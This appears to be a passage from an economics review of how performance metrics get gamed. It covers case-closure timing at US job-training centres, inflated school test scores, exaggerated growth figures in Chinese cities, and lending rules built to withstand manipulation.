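Covariance measures how far two quantities move together, without adjusting for how much each varies. In *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, Sloof and van Praag (2014) explain that a fall in correlation shows that the metric distorts behaviour, while a fall in covariance shows that agents are doing things that reduce true value, provided that overall incentives have not weakened.

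The test detects gaming only when some agents game more than others. If every programmer added the same amount of padding, the correlation would stay at 0.71. For the same reason, the test would miss the gaming in Holmström's model of career concerns, where all agents in the same position inflate their scores equally.

A metric's correlation with company value can fall after adoption even without gaming. Sloof and van Praag note that a company may adopt a metric just after it has tracked value unusually well, so the correlation would probably fall anyway. They compared American companies that began to pay executives by Economic Value Added, a measure of profit after the cost of capital, with similar companies that did not. Their results indicate that executives gamed the measure. Sloof and van Praag had to use a simplified version calculated from company accounts, and they stress that the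 alternatives to Economic Value Added may be worse.

### Job training and the 90-day rule

The metrics of the US federal job-training programme for poor adults are among the most closely studied. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, trace how the programme's rules changed over about two decades. The principal was the US Department of Labor, which wanted the some 620 local centres that ran the training to raise trainees' long-term earnings. Measuring that well is slow and expensive. An experiment at just 16 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. The Department therefore relied on quick measures, above all the share of trainees who had a job at termination, the day the centre closed their case.

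Centres seem to have gamed such measures even before the measures affected their budgets. When the Department first tried them, in the last years of an earlier programme, centres could choose when to end a trainee's enrolment, and many apparently kept unsuccessful trainees enrolled. The Department found that some people stayed on the rolls for two or three years after their last contact with the programme.

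The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 tied modest budget increases to the performance measures. The Department of Labor also began requiring centres to end the enrolment of anyone who had received no training for 90 days. This ruled out the longest delays, but centres could still choose the date within that period.

Training centres timed the closing of trainees' cases to maximise their scores. On average, they closed the case of a trainee who already had a job on the last day of training. If a jobless trainee found work within 90 days after training, the centre closed the case as soon as the job began. It closed the remaining cases on the last day allowed. According to Heckman and colleagues, this timing raised the recorded employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%. If centres had closed every case when training ended, their rates would have been about 20% lower.

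Timing the wage measure took more judgement. A trainee might move to a better-paid job within the window, but about a quarter of trainees employed at termination no longer had that job three months later. When trainees changed jobs within the window, centres were more likely to have closed the case before the move if the new job paid less.

### What to do with jobless trainees at year-end

Because of the 90-day window, centres usually ended the financial year with some jobless people who had finished training. They could count these people in the current year or the next. A centre earned its award if its employment rate for the year met a standard set for that centre. Suppose the standard is 64%, and a centre has counted 200 people so far and has 20 jobless people waiting to be counted.

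| Employed among the 200 | Rate so far | Best number to terminate now | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 72.5% | 20 | The rate stays above 64% |
| 134 | 67% | 9 | A tenth would push the rate below 64% |
| 128 | 64% | 0 | Even one would lose the award |
| 120 | 60% | 20 | The award is lost already, so next year can start clean |

Actual centres behaved much like this. Near the end of the year, centres doing very well or very badly against the standard terminated jobless trainees sooner. Concern for trainees can't easily explain this pattern, since a trainee's needs do not depend on the centre's average for the year.

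Centres that did more of this timing produced smaller earnings gains per trainee, which suggests it was not just harmless bookkeeping. Courty and Marschke conclude that watching the caseload took staff time away from training. Another possible explanation is that badly managed centres both train people poorly and focus too much on their scores.

Comparing months instead of centres gives a similar result. Centres were more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme's year, and people who trained in June gained less. However, June trainees may have differed from others in ways the records don't show.

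### New measures and new responses

By 1990, government investigators had warned that centres were concentrating on quick job placement, which did little for trainees' skills. The Department replaced the measures taken at termination with measures of employment and earnings over the three months after it. This made the old timing strategy less useful, because a centre could no longer wait to see a result before choosing the date to record it.

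In early 1994, Courty and Marschke asked managers how they had responded. Sixteen centres received the survey and eleven answered the relevant questions. Nine of those said staff now kept in touch with trainees or employers during the 13-week follow-up period. One centre phoned trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13 and offered help to anyone out of work. Another paid for childcare, transport and clothing for trainees who had jobs. Some centres also pressed employers to keep trainees on.

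Much of this help was probably useful, and keeping a job for three months may help a trainee keep it longer. But managers reported that after the third month they offered no placement help or counselling and did not contact the trainee again. The new measures may only have moved the centres' attention from the day of termination to a day three months later. The managers mostly answered from memory, so the survey is better evidence of what they did than of how often they did it.

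In the same reform, the Department dropped a measure of cost per trainee placed in a job. A centre's budget was fixed, so it could lower this figure only by placing more people, and officials thought the measure discouraged longer training. Gerald Marschke later found that the change had backfired, because centres offered more classroom vocational training, which raised earnings less than the other main kinds. The switch to follow-up measures, by contrast, seems to have encouraged more effective training.

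The next reform took effect in 2000 under the Workforce Investment Act. It lengthened the follow-up period to six months, added surveys of trainees and employers, and introduced a comparison of trainees' earnings before and after the programme. This comparison seems closer to true value, but it can overstate the benefit of training because people often enrol just after their earnings have dropped. If someone who normally earns $1,000 a month enrols after a drop to $400 and later returns to $1,000, the measure would show a gain of $600 a month even if the training was worthless.

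The reform also stopped automatically adjusting targets for the kinds of people a centre enrolled. Barnow and Smith cite a brief federal survey of some states that found centres were registering half as many people as before. Start-up problems may account for part of the drop, but local offices were also reluctant to register people who might lower their results, especially on the earnings measure.

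### Choosing trainees who would succeed anyway

Critics had feared this kind of selection from the start. In Tennessee in 1987, 70.7% of trainees found a job. By one study's estimate, the figure would have been 61.6% if eligible people had enrolled at random. Barnow and Smith point out that centres may not have caused the whole gap. Many eligible people had steady jobs or did not want a job, so they had little reason to apply.

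Where centres did favour applicants who were likely to succeed, this probably did little harm. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in an article also called *The Performance of Performance Standards*, found that short-term results were only weakly related to long-term effects, and sometimes in the wrong direction. If people who do well after training gain neither more nor less from it than others, favouring them leaves the programme's average benefit unchanged. Favouring them still makes the score misleading and may deny places to people the law meant to help. Barnow and Smith list seven studies of American employment programmes, and only one found the usual measures to be a fairly reliable guide to a programme's effect on earnings.

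Staff at the centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, instead tended to accept applicants with poor job prospects, even though this lowered the centre's score. The researchers attributed this to a social worker's wish to help the people who needed it most. Braganza's model gave agents a similar motive, which kept them from drifting all the way towards the metric.

### Who learned from experience

Courty and Marschke describe the programme's history as a loop in which the Department introduces a measure, managers learn to game it, and the Department finds out and revises it. The Department's actions are better documented than the managers'. When it dropped the cost measure, for example, officials wrote that research and experience had revealed an unintended effect on longer training.

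Politics, lobbying or chance could also have produced these changes. Courty and Marschke cannot rule this out, though they say they found no evidence for it in the changes they studied. But they also report that the companies that sold classroom training had lobbied to get rid of the cost measure.

There is less evidence that managers learned by trial and error. Their timing matched the best response to the rules and changed when the rules changed, but standard theory predicts the same for an agent that simply calculates the best response. The timing data come from the late 1980s, when centres had already worked under the 90-day rule for several years. Records from the first months of a new rule could show whether centres approached the best timing gradually or adopted it at once.

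The correlation test was also first applied to the follow-up measures. The Department had data on trainees' long-term gains from before and after it began to reward these measures, so Courty and Marschke could check whether the correlation between the measures and the gains had weakened. They found some evidence that it had, which Sloof and van Praag describe as weak.

The idea behind the test also explains why a principal may have to learn by experience. Before a measure carries a reward, people have little reason to game it, so it may track true value closely even if it is easy to manipulate. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Dynamics of Performance-Measurement Systems*, model an organisation that manages its measures as it discovers gaming. They argue that the only way to find a good measure is to try it out. The Department could have run a perfect study of employment rates in 1980 and still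 have chosen a measure that stopped working once money depended on it.

### Test scores that rise and fall with the test

Linn (2001) recounts in *Assessments and Accountability (Condensed version)* that American schools used tests mainly to select students in the 1950s. By the 1980s, many states and districts were using them to hold teachers and schools accountable. Scores rose, and in 1988 a critic named Cannell reported that almost every state claimed to be above the national average. Linn and two colleagues followed up and concluded that the gains were partly spurious, since an independent national assessment did not show them.

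In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) tested the same suspicion in a large, poor urban district that had switched commercial tests after 1986. In 1990, they gave the old test to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools. The table shows the median school's score in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national average for the spring of third grade and each tenth is about a month of schooling.

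| | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Old test, 1986 (its last year in use) | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| New test, 1987 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| New test, 1990 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Old test again, 1990 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, scores fell by about half a school year when the new test was introduced and had recovered by 1990. Part of the fall was unrelated to teaching, because the new test compared pupils with a more recent and stronger national sample. But pupils in 1990 did about four months worse on the old test than pupils in 1986 had. Anyone who saw only the official scores would have thought performance had returned to its earlier level.

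Some schools had much larger gaps. The highest-scoring school on the new test had a median of 8.4, while no school scored above 5.1 on the old one. In five of the 36 schools, scores were at least a year lower on the old test than on the new one.

Pupils may not try hard on a researcher's test that doesn't count. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave another group of pupils a second version of the new test, with different questions of the same kind. These pupils scored within a month of their official results, so a lack of effort probably does not explain the gap, although practice from the official test could have masked some lack of effort. The result also makes it unlikely that teachers had simply leaked the questions. A third group took a test of the same content in other formats, such as open-ended questions. After an adjustment for the harder formats, these pupils scored seven months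 lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading than on the official test.

The results in mathematics suggest that schools learned quickly. Much of the recovery came between the first and second years of the new test. Pupils' scores on the old test fell over the same four years, as expected if teachers had stopped preparing them for it. Schools apparently gamed the old metric less because it no longer brought a reward, and gamed the new one instead. An agent with a long memory, such as the mean-based learner, might have kept up the old drills much longer.

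Reading fits this account less well. Scores fell by eight months when the new test was introduced and hardly recovered afterward. In 1990, the middle school did slightly better on the old test than on the new one. The data don't show why the two subjects differed, though reading may be harder to coach.

*Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that the evidence for inflated scores is thin, and objects that the study by Koretz and colleagues names neither the district nor the tests. The objection has some merit, because outsiders cannot check the results, and the results cover one grade in one district. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality to get any district to take part, and another district withdrew weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified.

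Brian Jacob later studied how Chicago schools responded to an accountability policy that the city introduced in 1996–1997. Mathematics and reading scores rose sharply. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education, made more pupils repeat a year, and gave less attention to science and social studies, which mattered less under the policy. Jacob and Steven Levitt also developed a way to detect outright cheating, which Heckman and colleagues summarise. It flags classes with both unexpected swings in scores and suspicious answer patterns. Good teaching can raise a class's scores suddenly, but it is unlikely to produce odd answer patterns as well.

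### Growth figures in Chinese cities

Chinese officials compete for promotion partly on economic growth, and local governments help produce the figures their superiors use to judge them. *Bureaucrats, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation* examines how much cities exaggerate their economic performance. The exaggeration grows during the first term of a city's top official and peaks in the last year. Officials exaggerate more when their competitors do and when political competition is stronger. Exaggerating also improves their chances of promotion.

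The rise over the term might occur because officials gradually learn what they can get away with, or because they plan ahead and save their largest exaggerations for the year when they matter most. Behaviour in second terms could help to distinguish these explanations, since officials should continue to exaggerate if they have learned to do so, but exaggerate less after the deadline if they were responding to it.

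An official who plans ahead has another reason to delay exaggerating growth, because exaggerations compound. Suppose a city's economy grows by 8% a year and the official reports 10%. The reported economy is 1.9% larger than the real one after one year and 9.6% larger after five, and the official must then maintain the whole gap or report a slump. If the official instead reports honestly for four years and exaggerates only in the fifth, reported growth in the final year is still 10%, but the gap is 1.9%.

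The study also finds three influences that reduce exaggeration. The first is the ratchet effect, which led factory managers in planned economies to hide real output. Here it makes the figures more accurate, because officials who are tempted to overstate their results know that doing so would raise next year's target. Officials also exaggerate less when they can blame a predecessor, perhaps because a weak start then does less damage to their careers. Finally, exaggeration is lower in cities with better local institutions.

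These findings fit the selection models in one respect. If exaggeration improves the chances of promotion, more of the officials who rise to supervise others will be people who exaggerated. However, the study's results concern cities, so they do not show whether promoted officials tolerate more exaggeration from their subordinates.

### Designing a metric with gaming in mind

Some principals try to limit gaming before it starts. In a study of car dealerships that Heckman and colleagues describe, Gibbs and others found that firms paid managers by several measures that offset one another's weaknesses. The firms gave less weight to measures that discouraged cooperation or encouraged short-term thinking, and added bonuses that depended on a superior's judgement. The study shows that firms anticipate gaming, but not that they prevent it.

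For job training, Courty and Marschke suggest measuring each trainee's employment on a random day within a fixed period. If the period is 26 weeks, a subsidy that keeps someone in work for one week adds only 1/26 as much to the centre's expected score as it would if the centre knew the date in advance. The centre would do better to help trainees stay in work throughout. Random dates should also work on managers who learn only from past results, because they would find that last-minute fixes rarely raised their scores.

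Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight tested a different approach in a field experiment in Kenya, where lenders use phone records to decide who gets a small loan. Participants installed a smartphone app that paid them according to how they used their phones. The researchers estimated how hard people found it to change each kind of behaviour, then built a decision rule that accounted for how people would respond to it. When participants knew how the rules worked, this rule outperformed one from standard machine learning.

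A small calculation shows where the gain comes from. Suppose a lender predicts income from one feature of phone use that would track income perfectly if nobody manipulated it. Both have a variance of 1. Once people know the weight w that the lender puts on the feature, each inflates it by w times a personal factor, which is larger for people who find manipulation easy. This factor is unrelated to income and has a variance of 0.5. The lender can subtract the average inflation but not the differences between people, so her average squared error is

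(1 − w)² + 0.5w⁴

| How the lender chooses the weight | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores manipulation | 1 | 0.50 |
| Retrains repeatedly on the latest data | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Allows for manipulation in advance | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Retraining achieves most of the improvement here, but only after the lender has seen people respond. It also does not reach the best weight, because at each step the lender treats the current amount of manipulation as fixed, when a lower weight would reduce it.

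The Kenyan method shortens the cycle that the Department of Labor went through over two decades, but it still requires a trial. The researchers had to see people change their behaviour before they could estimate how hard the changes were to make. The changes may get easier as people practise or share tricks, and a lender who kept using the first estimates would then put too much weight on behaviour that had become easy to fake.
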